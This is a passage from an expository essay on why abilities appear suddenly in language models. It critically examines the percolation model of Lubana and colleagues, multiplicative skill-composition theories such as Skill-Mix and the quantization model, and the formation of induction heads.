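Nobody has a complete list of the regularities in real text, so Lubana and colleagues invented a language and trained a small transformer on it. Every sentence is a subject phrase followed by a verb phrase. In 40% of sentences, the verb phrase describes the subject, as in "is tall". In another 40%, it relates the subject to an object through one of 200 verbs, as in "walked to the library". In the remaining 20%, it joins two shorter verb phrases. The language's actual words are arbitrary symbols such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496".

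Besides this grammar, the language has type constraints, which are rules about which words can go together. For example, a man can be tall and can walk, but a telephone can't walk. The language contains 900 entities (the subjects and objects) and 18,000 properties, divided into 10 classes of 90 entities and 1,800 properties each. No property belongs to two classes.

Any entity can take any property of its class, but in the training sentences each entity occurs with only a random 15% of them, or 270. The other 85% of valid pairs never appear, so they can be used to test whether the model has learned the class or only the pairs it saw.

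The transformer had two layers with two attention heads each. It trained on 128 newly generated sentences per iteration for up to 100,000 iterations, and the researchers averaged their results over three runs with different seeds. Whole sentences almost never recurred, so the model had no fixed training set to memorise, unlike models in grokking experiments. It could still have memorised individual pairs of entity and property, which did recur.

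The training examples covered three tasks:

- *Free generation* (80% of examples): produce any valid sentence.
- *Unscrambling* (10%): put the shuffled words of a sentence back in order. The researchers chose this task partly because Wei and colleagues had listed a version of it among the sudden abilities of large models.
- *Conditional generation* (10%): write a valid sentence that contains certain given words.

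The order parameters are the share of generated sentences that obey the grammar and the share that pass the type checks. A relative type check tests whether the subject, verb and object fit together, and a descriptive type check tests whether an entity can have the property the sentence gives it.

### Three phases of learning

After about 100 iterations, the model began to produce grammatical sentences. At the same time, it started to put more individual words in the right position when unscrambling, but it remained poor at both unscrambling and conditional generation.

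At around 1,000 iterations, grammaticality first reached its maximum, accuracy on relative type checks rose from almost zero to perfect, and the loss fell suddenly. Unscrambling and conditional generation improved abruptly shortly afterwards. The gain in unscrambling came mostly from sentences with a verb and an object, which the model could reorder without knowing which properties belong to which entity. The model's accuracy on descriptive type checks stayed slightly above 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

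The last phase began around 10,000 iterations, when accuracy on descriptive type checks started to rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of iterations. After a slight delay, unscrambling and conditional generation began to improve in the same way.

Scoring can't account for the changes at 1,000 iterations, because the loss on individual tasks, which is a continuous measure, also dropped. The loss over all tasks looked smoother, probably because of averaging.

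Lubana and colleagues interpret the last phase as a switch from memorising pairs to generalising. They support this with an estimate of how well a model could do by memorising alone:

accuracy = 0.1 + 0.15 × (share of the training pairs that the model has memorised)

The 0.1 stands for lucky guesses, and the 0.15 is the share of valid pairs that occur in training. If a model memorizes a pair only after four exposures, the estimate at 10,000 iterations is about 15%, and the researchers put the upper limit at 20%. The trained model eventually reached 30–35%.

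Two problems weaken the comparison. Later in training, a model could have memorised every pair it was shown, which raises the limit to 25%. More importantly, the estimate applies to valid pairs drawn at random. In free generation the model generates the pair itself, so a model that had memorised one valid property for each entity could pass every descriptive check by repeating those properties.

Another of their measurements is better evidence of generalisation. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to sentences built from training pairs and to sentences built from any valid pairs, and found the first kind only very slightly more probable. Once the model had learned the type constraints, it assigned far lower probabilities to sentences that broke them. A model that had learned only the training pairs should have treated the unseen valid pairs much more like errors.

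### How a chain of seen pairs reaches an unseen one

To model this kind of inference, Lubana and colleagues record the training pairs in a matrix D, with a 1 for each pair that the training sentences contain and a 0 for each pair that they don't. Lubana and colleagues give an example with three entities and three properties:

| | walk | stoic | ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
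| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The training data describe men as walking and as stoic, but describe lawyers only as walking. A learner could still infer that lawyers can be stoic, because lawyers share a property with men. To express this, multiply D by its transpose, which has the rows and columns swapped. The product DDᵀ counts how many properties each pair of entities shares:

| | man | lawyer | telephone |
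|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| lawyer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying this result by D passes the properties along to related entities:

| | walk | stoic | ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| lawyer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entry for a stoic lawyer has changed from 0 to 1. It stands for a single chain: lawyer, walk, man, stoic. The general formula for n rounds of inference is

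T(n) = (DDᵀ)ⁿ D

and each additional round allows chains that are two links longer. The entry for a ringing lawyer stays at 0 however many rounds there are, because no chain leads from lawyers to ringing.

The same information can be drawn as a network, with entities on one side, properties on the other, and a link for every pair in the training data. Men, lawyers, walking and stoicism form one cluster, while telephones and ringing form another. In this model, the transformer has learned a class once it has trained on enough pairs to connect the class's entities and properties in one large cluster. The matrices describe which inferences the data would support, not what the transformer computes internally.

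### Deriving the threshold

Percolation theory deals with the question of when scattered links join up into a large cluster. Take a class with |E| entities and |K| properties, and suppose that each possible link is present with probability p, independently of the others. Start from some entity and follow a link to a property. That property has links to p(|E| − 1) other entities on average, and each of those has links to p(|K| − 1) further properties. One round trip therefore multiplies the number of properties within reach by

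p² (|E| − 1)(|K| − 1)

If this number is below 1, the chains die out after a few steps and only small clusters exist. If it is above 1, they keep branching and a large cluster forms. The percolation threshold is the value of p at which it equals 1:

p_c = 1/√((|E| − 1)(|K| − 1)) ≈ 1/√(|E||K|)

Lubana and colleagues derive the same result more rigorously with generating functions. Both derivations assume that the chains rarely loop back on themselves, which is reasonable while links are sparse.

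For one class of the artificial language, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the threshold is

p_c ≈ 1/√(90 × 1,800) = 1/√162,000 ≈ 0.0025

That is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs, or four to five properties per entity. The ten classes together need about 4,000 pairs. The formula gives the same figure for the whole language, √(900 × 18,000), so the number of classes doesn't affect the prediction.

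How quickly the cluster grows above the threshold follows from two equations. Let s_E be the share of entities in the large cluster and s_K the share of properties. An entity stays outside only if none of its links leads into the cluster, and the same goes for a property, so in a very large network

s_E = 1 − exp(−p|K| s_K)

s_K = 1 − exp(−p|E| s_E)

With the proportions of the artificial language, these equations give:

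| Pairs seen, as a multiple of the threshold | Pairs seen per class | Entities in the cluster | Properties in the cluster | Share of all pairs that a chain connects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 600 | 79% | 23% | 18% |
| 2 | 800 | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 100% | 89% | 89% |

At twice the threshold, a learner has seen only 0.5% of the pairs but could infer about a third of all pairs. This makes precise the premise that partial knowledge helps little, since the first 400 pairs support very few inferences and the next 400 support tens of thousands.

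The table also shows that the cluster grows steadily from zero at the threshold, without a jump. Physicists call this a second-order or continuous phase transition, and it appears on a graph as a bend. This agrees with the last phase of the experiment, in which accuracy began to rise without a jump. It doesn't explain the much more abrupt changes at 1,000 iterations, when the model learned the grammar and the verbs. The published definition of emergence requires discontinuous improvement, which the percolation model doesn't predict. An earlier version of the paper required only nonlinear improvement, which fits the percolation model better.

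### Whether the transition moves as predicted

The transformer is trained on about the same number of pairs in each iteration, so the number of iterations to reach the threshold should grow as √(|E||K|). If the number of entities is fixed, quadrupling the number of properties should double the number of iterations before the transition.

Lubana and colleagues tested this by training models on languages with between 14,800 and 38,800 properties, in steps of 1,600. The extra descriptive properties delayed progress on descriptive type checks and on unscrambling descriptive sentences, but had no noticeable effect on when the models learned the grammar, passed the relative type checks or unscrambled sentences with a verb and an object. The delay affected only the abilities that depend on the enlarged part of the language, which is better evidence of a causal connection than the correlation their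 definition requires.

To measure the delay, the researchers divided the number of iterations by |K|^a and looked for the exponent a that made the curves for all the languages bend at the same point. For descriptive type checks, an exponent of 0.5 worked, as the percolation model predicts. It also worked with 1,800 entities and with only two classes. The researchers call the agreement "a strong qualitative match".

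The test covers a narrow range, because the largest language has only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest. Over that range, a square-root law predicts a delay by a factor of 1.6. A much simpler theory is that the model has to see each property a certain number of times to learn its class, whatever it knows about other properties. That theory predicts a delay proportional to |K|, which is a factor of 2.6. For one measure, the average probability of a valid property, the researchers found that any exponent between 0.5 and 1 could align the curves. They chose 0.5 because it aligned the bends better when they plotted the results a second way. The results favour the square root, but with three runs per language and a comparison by eye, a somewhat larger exponent is still possible.

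They also did not vary the number of entities over a similar range. The formula treats entities and properties alike, so doubling the entities should delay the transition by a factor of about 1.4. Checking this would be a useful independent test.

Unscrambling does not fit the prediction. The point at which models began to unscramble descriptive sentences scaled roughly as |K|^1.5, so it came about 4 times later for the largest language than for the smallest. A second method, which fitted two straight lines to each accuracy curve and took the point where they met as the transition, gave an exponent of 1.4. With 1,800 entities, the exponent rose to about 2. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the model has to learn a separate circuit for unscrambling on top of the grammar and the type constraints, but they do not explain the exponent.

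Unscrambling resembles a benchmark task more than any other part of the experiment does. Descriptive type checks measure the structure almost directly, while unscrambling is an ability that uses it. If the structure appears after a time proportional to |K|^0.5 and the ability after a time proportional to |K|^1.5, the ratio between the two times grows in proportion to |K|. In a much larger language, the model could therefore have the structure long before it could do the task. The unscrambling results support the idea that the structure is necessary, but not the hypothesis's premise that the jump falls where the structure reaches its critical amount.

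### Whether it falls in the right place

The exponent describes how the transition moves, and the threshold formula also predicts where it should occur. About a quarter of the sentences describe an entity, so each iteration of 128 sentences shows the model about 32 pairs, or roughly three per class. At that rate, a class reaches its threshold of 400 pairs after about 125 iterations. The observed transition came at around 10,000 iterations, some 80 times later. By then the model had seen about 18,000 different pairs in each class, more than 40 times the threshold.

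Perhaps a model has to see a pair more than once before the link counts. In their estimate for memorisation, Lubana and colleagues assume at least four sightings. If links in the percolation model also need four, a class reaches 400 of them after roughly 7,000 iterations, which is close to the observed transition. But the assumption also changes the predicted exponent, because pairs with four sightings are rare at first and then accumulate quickly, and each pair takes longer to recur in a larger language. Over the range that the researchers tested, the exponent becomes about 0.85, which is wrong. Requiring only one sighting gives the right exponent but puts the transition in the wrong place.

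Both can be right if each sighting has a small, fixed chance, about 1 in 80, of establishing a link. The number of links then grows in proportion to the number of sentences, which preserves the square root. However, the 1 in 80 comes from fitting the observed transition, so the transition's location no longer tests the theory. Physicists often accept this, because the location of a phase transition usually depends on details of the material that don't affect the exponents. But nobody could have used the model to predict when the ability would appear without first training a network.

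The speed of improvement after the transition raises a similar problem. If the transition at 10,000 iterations marks the threshold and links keep accumulating at the same rate, the network should have ten times the critical number of links by iteration 100,000. Chains would then connect 89% of pairs, according to the table above, but accuracy reached only 30–35%. The gap is large even allowing for Lubana and colleagues' points that the size of the cluster is hard to measure in a trained network and that accuracy need not be proportional to it.

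The length of the chains may be part of the explanation. The percolation threshold includes inferences through any number of intermediate links, and Lubana and colleagues note that their comparison is exact only for an infinite number of steps. If the model can use only the shortest indirect chains, such as lawyer–walk–man–stoic, a typical pair is connected once p³|E||K| reaches about 1. For one class, that requires about 3,000 pairs, which the model has seen after roughly 1,000 iterations. The exponent then becomes 2/3.

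Their attention maps suggest another possible bottleneck. In descriptive sentences, attention from the linking verb and the property to the subject stayed low until about 30,000 iterations. To choose a property that suits the subject, the network has to move information about the subject to the right position. The links could therefore have been sufficient for some time before the network could use them effectively.

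### From the artificial language to real text

Lubana and colleagues leave natural language to future work. They suggest searching the saved training checkpoints of open models such as Pythia for the regularities behind emergent capabilities, and testing whether the theory predicts when the capabilities appear. At least three differences would make this hard.

In the artificial language, the links are spread evenly at random. In real text a few words combine with almost everything and most combine with very little. The general formula for the threshold allows for this:

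p_c = √( ⟨k⟩_E ⟨k⟩_K / (⟨k(k − 1)⟩_E ⟨k(k − 1)⟩_K) )

Here k is the number of partners a word can have, and angle brackets denote averages over the entities or the properties. A few words with very many partners raise the denominator much more than the numerator, which lowers the threshold. For instance, if 99% of properties fit 10 entities each and 1% fit 1,000, the threshold is about five times lower than if every property fitted the average number, about 20. With some very uneven distributions, the large cluster also grows more gradually once it has formed. In real text, therefore, percolation might well produce an early, gradual improvement rather than a late, sudden one.

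The classes of the artificial language also share no properties, whereas in English, men and telephones can both be old or heavy. A single shared property links the two clusters, so a learner that relied on chains alone would conclude that telephones can be stoic. A realistic version of the model would have to weigh how many properties two entities share. The preprint points to the related problem of community detection in network theory, which is to find groups with many links inside them and fewer between them. The threshold for detecting these groups depends on network size in the same way as p_c does.

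The third difference concerns arithmetic. Percolation explains how a learner discovers that two things belong to the same category. If a model has seen 48 and 76 in similar contexts, it could use chains of this kind to infer that both are numbers and that "48 plus 76" should be followed by another number. But to work out that the number is 124, it needs a procedure that produces different answers for different members of the category. The percolation model may describe how a network acquires the categories that such a procedure operates on, for example by learning that a 7 in the tens column plays the same role in every sum. It has nothing that corresponds to adding or carrying, however, so it is at best an incomplete explanation of arithmetic.

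### Later claims of phase transitions

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, the 2025 preprint on miniature models mentioned earlier, studied a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained to predict text one character at a time on a small collection of Shakespeare. The study tracked the average length of the words the model produced, the numbers of correct and incorrect words, and how far the statistics of its vocabulary departed from a random pattern. Several of these measures changed together early in training, as the model went from producing fragments to producing coherent words, but the loss showed no corresponding change.

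The researchers present their measures as continuous, and therefore as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues. But a word counts as correct only if every character is right, so the number of correct words behaves much like exact match and can rise steeply while the loss falls smoothly. To show that the rise reflects more than this scoring effect, the researchers would need to compare it with the rise that character accuracy alone would produce. They also repeat a caution from a review by Bahri and colleagues that neural networks in training are far from thermal equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor for a change in how learning proceeds.

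*Phase-Transitional Scaling*, whose abstract appears on the NeurIPS website, makes the broader claim that certain emergent abilities in large models can be described by an S-shaped curve with two parameters, the location of the threshold and its sharpness. The abstract reports that this curve fit better in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 capabilities. It attributes the location mainly to data complexity, which accounts for 89% of the variation, and the sharpness mainly to training dynamics, which account for 76%. It also reports that the curves for different architectures largely coincided after rescaling, and that predictions for new cases were four times as accurate as those of power laws.

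A good fit to an S-shaped curve is weak evidence of a phase transition. Any score that starts near zero and ends near 100% will trace something like an S, including exact match under Schaeffer and colleagues' formula. Fitting better than a power law also means little if the scores are percentages, because a power law has no upper limit. The link between a task's complexity and the model size at which scores rise would be more informative, unless complex tasks also have longer answers, which shift the rise towards larger models too. The abstract connects the curve to percolation, to an averaged description of many interacting parts, and to random noise that pushes training over a barrier. If all three theories produce the same curve, the fit can't distinguish between them.

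Finite-size scaling goes beyond curve fitting by examining how a transition changes with the size of the system. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists it among the tools for analysing emergence. The percolation transition is blurred in a small network of links and sharpens as the network grows, whereas the exact-match curve under Schaeffer and colleagues' formula does not sharpen as answers get longer. The difficulty is deciding what counts as the size of the system. In the artificial language, it is the number of entities and properties, which the researchers can set. For a model trained on web text, it would have to be the number of concepts that a capability depends on, and there is no agreed way to count these for three-digit addition or exam questions.

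## Skills that work only in combination

A model can fail at a task that depends on just a few skills, because it may need all of them at once. On this account, a model learns skills such as single-digit addition and carrying separately, and its success rate on the whole task is roughly the product of its success rates on each skill.

### Multiplying success rates

Suppose a task needs k skills, the model applies them correctly with probabilities s₁, s₂ and so on, and failures are independent. Then

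success on the task = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_k

If all the skills improve together, tasks that need three or ten of them lag behind:

| Success on each skill | Task that needs three skills | Task that needs ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.107 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.349 |

From the top row to the bottom, success on each skill less than doubles, while success on the three-skill task rises almost sixfold. The three-skill curve bends upward more than it jumps. On a task that needs ten skills, success stays close to zero for most of the range.

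Whether the skills fail independently matters here too. If a task needs three skills that each work 90% of the time, it succeeds 90% of the time when all three fail on the same problems, but only 70% of the time when no two fail on the same problem.

The skills also don't have to improve together. If two of them are at 0.95 and the third rises from 0.1 to 0.9, success on the task rises in proportion, from 0.09 to 0.81. Performance on the task then improves suddenly only if the third skill does, and multiplication doesn't explain why that skill would improve suddenly.

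### Shapes, colours and sizes

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Each image showed one object, labelled by shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small), giving eight possible classes. The 5,000 training images covered only four: a starting class and three others that each differ from it in one label. The researchers then asked the model to generate the missing classes. The hardest was the small blue triangle, which differs from every training class in at least two labels.

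Three simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were each right, and the researchers multiplied these to get the model's accuracy. Shapes and sizes were roughly right by the fourth pass through the training data, but nearly everything came out red until the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, the model could produce blue objects that differed by one label from those in its training data. Around the fortieth, it fairly suddenly managed the small blue triangle. When the researchers added the three probabilities instead, progress on the small blue triangle looked smooth.

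The multiplication is therefore partly built into the score. An image counts as right only if all three visible features are right, as in exact-match scoring of a three-part answer. In the separate scores, colour also lagged behind shape and size until the end of training, so the late rise for the small blue triangle is largely due to colour. The experiment is good evidence that one slow skill can hold back a combination, but weaker evidence that several gradual improvements add up to a jump.

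The formula multiplies the success rates of individual skills, which only makes sense if the network has learned those skills separately. In a variant of the experiment, it had fused two of them. The researchers chose training classes in which the label "small" occurred only with triangles, and the model then drew small triangles when they asked for small circles. Further training on the missing classes either left the error in place or overwrote things the model had learned before.

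Okawa and colleagues repeated the main test on photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the three features. The order of learning held only partly, because the model mastered one unseen combination before the combinations it had trained on. The researchers warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models.

They also offer a toy formula. At every training step a network has a fixed chance p of learning each of n skills, and it never forgets one. The probability that it has all n after t steps is

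P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.01, this probability reaches one half after about 69 steps for one skill, 157 for three and 269 for ten, so needing ten skills instead of one delays the ability by a factor of about four. Okawa and colleagues describe learning as much sharper when n is larger. That is true only relative to the delay, so the rise looks abrupt only on a logarithmic axis. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the number of steps by 22 for one skill and by only 3 for ten, but it takes slightly more steps with ten skills (296 against 219).

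### From lower loss to combined skills

Real text calls for far more than three skills. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, try to derive how a model comes to combine them from the way its loss falls with scale, without modelling the network at all. They start from three premises:

1. Understanding a piece of text, anything from a paragraph to a few pages, requires k skills, and these are a random draw from a large set.
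2. Multiple-choice questions can test that understanding, and a model's loss on the questions closely tracks its excess loss, the part of its prediction error that a perfect model would avoid.
3. Excess loss falls with scale along a known curve.

The curve they use comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla models. With N parameters and D training tokens,

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.61 represents the unpredictability of language itself. The other two terms are the excess, which roughly halves when both N and D grow tenfold.

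Next they link each piece of text to the skills it needs. Competence on a skill is the share of its linked pieces that the model understands. Because the links are random and there are far more pieces than skills, the model's mistakes cannot be concentrated on many skills at once. If the model misunderstands 10% of all pieces and each piece needs eight skills, their inequality guarantees that at least 80% of the skills have a competence of about 0.69 or more, whichever pieces the model misunderstands.

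A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data, makes mistakes on only 5% of the pieces. If the pieces are joined in pairs, the model makes a mistake on at most 10% of the pairs. Each joined pair draws on 16 random skills, which can be regrouped as eight random pairs of skills. The larger model therefore has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the smaller one had for single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four skills, and another to groups of eight.

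With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ordered groups of eight, far more than any training text could contain. If the theory is right, large models must handle combinations they have never seen. The theory doesn't predict a sudden jump, and Arora and Goyal write that "slow emergence" would be the more accurate term for most tasks.

Only the third premise rests on measurement, and researchers measured the loss over a whole mixture of text. Arora and Goyal concede that they cannot predict how fast the loss falls within one field such as mathematics, so their theory does not predict when a model will learn arithmetic. They assume that skills are drawn at random, which is doubtful for text in which a few skills, such as carrying and place value, nearly always occur together. They also assume that suitable questions exist, but they prove this only for an artificial kind of question that asks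 which of two long lists contains the next word.

Arora and Goyal's result on combinations of skills also depends partly on how they define competence. Every piece of text that tests one skill also involves k − 1 others, and a mistake on the piece counts against all k. They chose this accounting because it is conservative and avoids defining what it means to combine skills. But it makes competence on combinations a much smaller step than it would be if each skill had been measured alone.

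### Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), which shares both of those authors, turned the idea into a test. A model must write a short text on a random topic that illustrates k skills drawn at random from a list of 101. In one example, the text must be about sewing, have at most two sentences, and contain a metaphor, a red herring and a *modus ponens* (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; hence Q"). To get full marks, the text must illustrate every skill, stay on topic, make sense and have no more than k − 1 sentences. GPT-4 graded 100 combinations for each value of k, and the best of three attempts counted.

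The results allow a rough check of multiplication. *Skill-Mix* also reports the average share of skill points that a model earned, counting only texts that met the other requirements. If the skills succeed or fail independently, this share to the power of k should match the rate of full marks. The table gives the measured percentage and, in brackets, the product:

| Skills to combine | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | LLaMA-2, 70 billion |
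|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 (92) | 53 (56) | 28 (38) |
| 3 | 68 (68) | 20 (21) | 2 (10) |
| 4 | 52 (60) | 8 (9) | 0 (4) |
| 5 | 36 (47) | 4 (3) | – |
| 6 | 29 (35) | – | – |

The agreement is close for the two OpenAI models, although GPT-4 falls short of the product with four or more skills. However, the share of skill points itself drops as k grows, from 0.96 to 0.84 for GPT-4. Extrapolating from pairs alone would have predicted 78% (0.96⁶) for six skills, but the actual figure was 29%. Larger combinations are harder than that extrapolation implies, perhaps partly because the model has to fit six skills into five sentences.

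Larger LLaMA-2 models also did better, as the theory predicts. Performance dropped off at two combined skills for the model with 7 billion parameters, and at three for those with 13 and 70 billion. The comparison isn't a clean test of the theory, because these models shared one training set, while the theory assumes that data grows with parameters. The theory is also about understanding text, not writing it.

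Yu and colleagues estimated how many of the skill combinations could have appeared in GPT-4's training data. In a stricter version of the test, which left out the most common skills, GPT-4 scored 12% with five skills and 8% with six. From how often the skills and topics appear in RedPajama, a public collection of text, they calculated that combinations in the training data could account for scores of at most about 7% and 0.1%. More than a third of the correct answers with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, would then use new combinations. The estimate assumes that RedPajama is similar to GPT-4's own training data and that skills occur independently, which they could check only for pairs.

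These results are for models from 2023, and the grades depend heavily on the grader. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 28% on pairs of skills when GPT-4 was the grader and 90% when LLaMA-2 was.

### Skills that arrive one at a time

Arora and Goyal begin with a smooth loss curve and derive skills from it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, go the other way and ask how sudden changes could produce a smooth curve. They assume that what a network learns comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and the network either has it or doesn't. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law. The k-th quantum helps to predict a randomly chosen token with probability

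p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where the constant ζ(α+1) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the average loss on a token is b before the network has the relevant quantum and a afterwards, then after n quanta the overall loss is approximately

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

This is a smooth power law, built entirely out of steps. For a simple case, take α = 1, b = 1 and a = 0:

| Quanta learned | Share of tokens that need the latest one | Remaining loss |
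|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.0061 |

When a model learns the hundredth quantum, the loss on the tokens that depend on it falls from 1 to 0, while the overall loss falls by only 0.00006. A model's ability to add could therefore jump with almost no visible change in the training loss.

The model also links when a network learns a skill to how often that skill helps in the training data. If a network needs 1,000 relevant examples to learn a skill, and the skill helps with one token in ten million, the network needs about ten billion tokens. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast capabilities this way, given an estimate of how often each skill helps. A task that needs several skills would improve suddenly if the network learns them in close succession, and gradually if it learns them far apart.

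They built an artificial task that fits the assumptions, made up of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies follow a power law. In each puzzle, the network must determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. Networks with one hidden layer learned each puzzle after a plateau, roughly in order from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly.

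Real language fits the theory less well. The researchers followed the loss on about 10 million tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several. They infer that most tokens depend on many quanta, but admit that a single smooth process might be the simpler explanation. Without repeated training runs, some of the sharp drops could also be noise. In the smallest model, they grouped 10,000 correctly predicted tokens by which weights mattered for the prediction. In one group, the tokens continued a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. The difference is within the uncertainty of at least 0.2, but the predictions of quite different theories would be too.

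*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which the exponents for parameters and training steps are equal, but doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling either.

### Separate parts and linked parts

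In the percolation model, links between concepts do little individually and become useful once they form a large cluster. The accounts in this section assume no such network, and each skill works as soon as the model acquires it. Performance on a task jumps either when the model acquires the last of several skills the task requires or when it suddenly acquires the one skill the task requires.

Removal experiments should distinguish the two models. If success is a product of skills, removing all the training examples for one of ten required skills should make the task fail completely, however good the other nine are. In the percolation model, removing a few random links from a large cluster should change almost nothing, because other chains reach the same places. To improve performance, extra practice on the weakest skill should help most if success is a product, whereas in the percolation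 model any new links within the right category help.

A single theory can also combine the two ideas. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a model that also has a critical point, in which clusters with power-law sizes arise from the structure of the data. Below the critical point, it reproduces the quantization model as a limiting case, so it derives the frequencies that Michaud and colleagues had to assume. But it suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel, so the quanta would not appear suddenly.

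### Multiplied skills or multiplied tokens

Multiplying the success rates of several skills gives a formula of the same form as the exact-match calculation, p^L for an answer of L tokens, so a steep curve fits both explanations. Their predictions differ when the number of skills doesn't match the length of the answer. "What is the last digit of 7 × 8 + 6?" has a one-digit answer but requires multiplying, adding and choosing the right digit, so only the skills explanation predicts extra steepness. Copying an eight-digit number is the reverse case, because it requires one skill but produces a long answer.

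Du and colleagues found a tipping point on exam questions where each answer is a single letter, so the multiplication of per-token accuracy across a long answer can't explain it. The need for several skills at once might, but testing that requires measuring the individual skills and the combined task separately in the same model.

*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) comes close to such a comparison. Its problems required models to find two or more facts in different places and combine them. LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters found 82% of the relevant facts but solved only 20% of the problems, even when several copies of the model shared the work. If every problem had required four facts, multiplying the success rates for finding each one would still predict that the model solved about 45%. With 15 problems per condition,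 this is weak evidence, but it suggests that combining facts adds a difficulty that the separate skills don't account for. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) identifies a plausible source of that difficulty: models must recognise that a task is a combination and match each skill to the right step.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests the product most directly. The researchers left the language models' weights unchanged and trained blocks of 20 input vectors. Each block made a model perform one operation on a string of digits. One block shifted the string to the left, so that 26647378 became 66473782, and another swapped neighbouring digits, which turned that result into 66747328. The researchers tested 27 usable ordered pairs of six such skills on four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

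Models averaged 88 to 100% accuracy when they ran the two operations in separate calls, with the first result written out in between. When both operations were in one prompt, accuracy was between 0.9 and 6.4%. For every model and every pair of operations, accuracy was significantly below the product of the two individual success rates in at least two of three repetitions. The answer has eight digits whether the model performs one operation or two, so answer length can't explain the drop.

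The new skills combined almost perfectly with older operations that had appeared beside them in training. When the researchers retrained each skill next to fixed partners in two of the models, the median accuracy of these pairs rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. Accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when they replaced the partners with separately trained blocks for the same operations, even though each of those blocks was at least 90% accurate alone. The blocks had adapted to particular partners, so being able to do both steps was not enough.

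The formula could still hold if passing the result of one step to the next counts as a further skill, but then the success rates of the visible skills no longer predict the result. However, the experiment adds skills to a model that is already trained, and skills that a network learns together in pretraining may combine much better, as the jointly trained operations did.

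## Attention patterns learned suddenly, and luck between training runs

A model can have every skill that a task requires and still fail because it doesn't combine information from the right parts of the text. In a transformer, attention heads move this information between positions. For each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and copies a mixture of the information at those positions in proportion to the weights. These weights make up the head's attention pattern. Several research groups argue that capabilities can appear suddenly because networks learn the right attention patterns suddenly. If so, the concepts that a task depends on may already have been in place before the capability appeared.

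### Induction heads

The best-studied example is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed how it forms, using 34 transformers. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", two heads in different layers work together to predict "sat":

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the position after it. The position of "sat" now also holds the information that "cat" came just before.
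2. At the second "cat", the induction head in a later layer searches for a position that follows an earlier "cat". It finds "sat" and copies it, which makes "sat" more probable as the next token.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training, so they amount to a general rule. (Symbolic induction heads, which matter for abstract reasoning, apply a similar rule to variables.)

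Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. During the same window, induction heads formed and the overall training loss had a small bump. None of this happened in a one-layer model, which can't link two heads to form an induction head.

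The new mistakes also fit the mechanism. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". After the transition, models became worse at predicting "Potter" because they predicted "Dursley" again.

Two interventions provide evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning. The researchers first changed the architecture so that a head could match on a mixture of each token and the one before it, without a separate copying step. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. The researchers also removed induction heads from small attention-only models, and almost all in-context learning disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that stage.

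For large models, the evidence is a correlation based on about 15 checkpoints per model. Olsson and colleagues mention that the networks may have learned at that point how to pass information between layers in general, which would be a common cause of induction heads and other mechanisms.

### Why the right pattern arrives late

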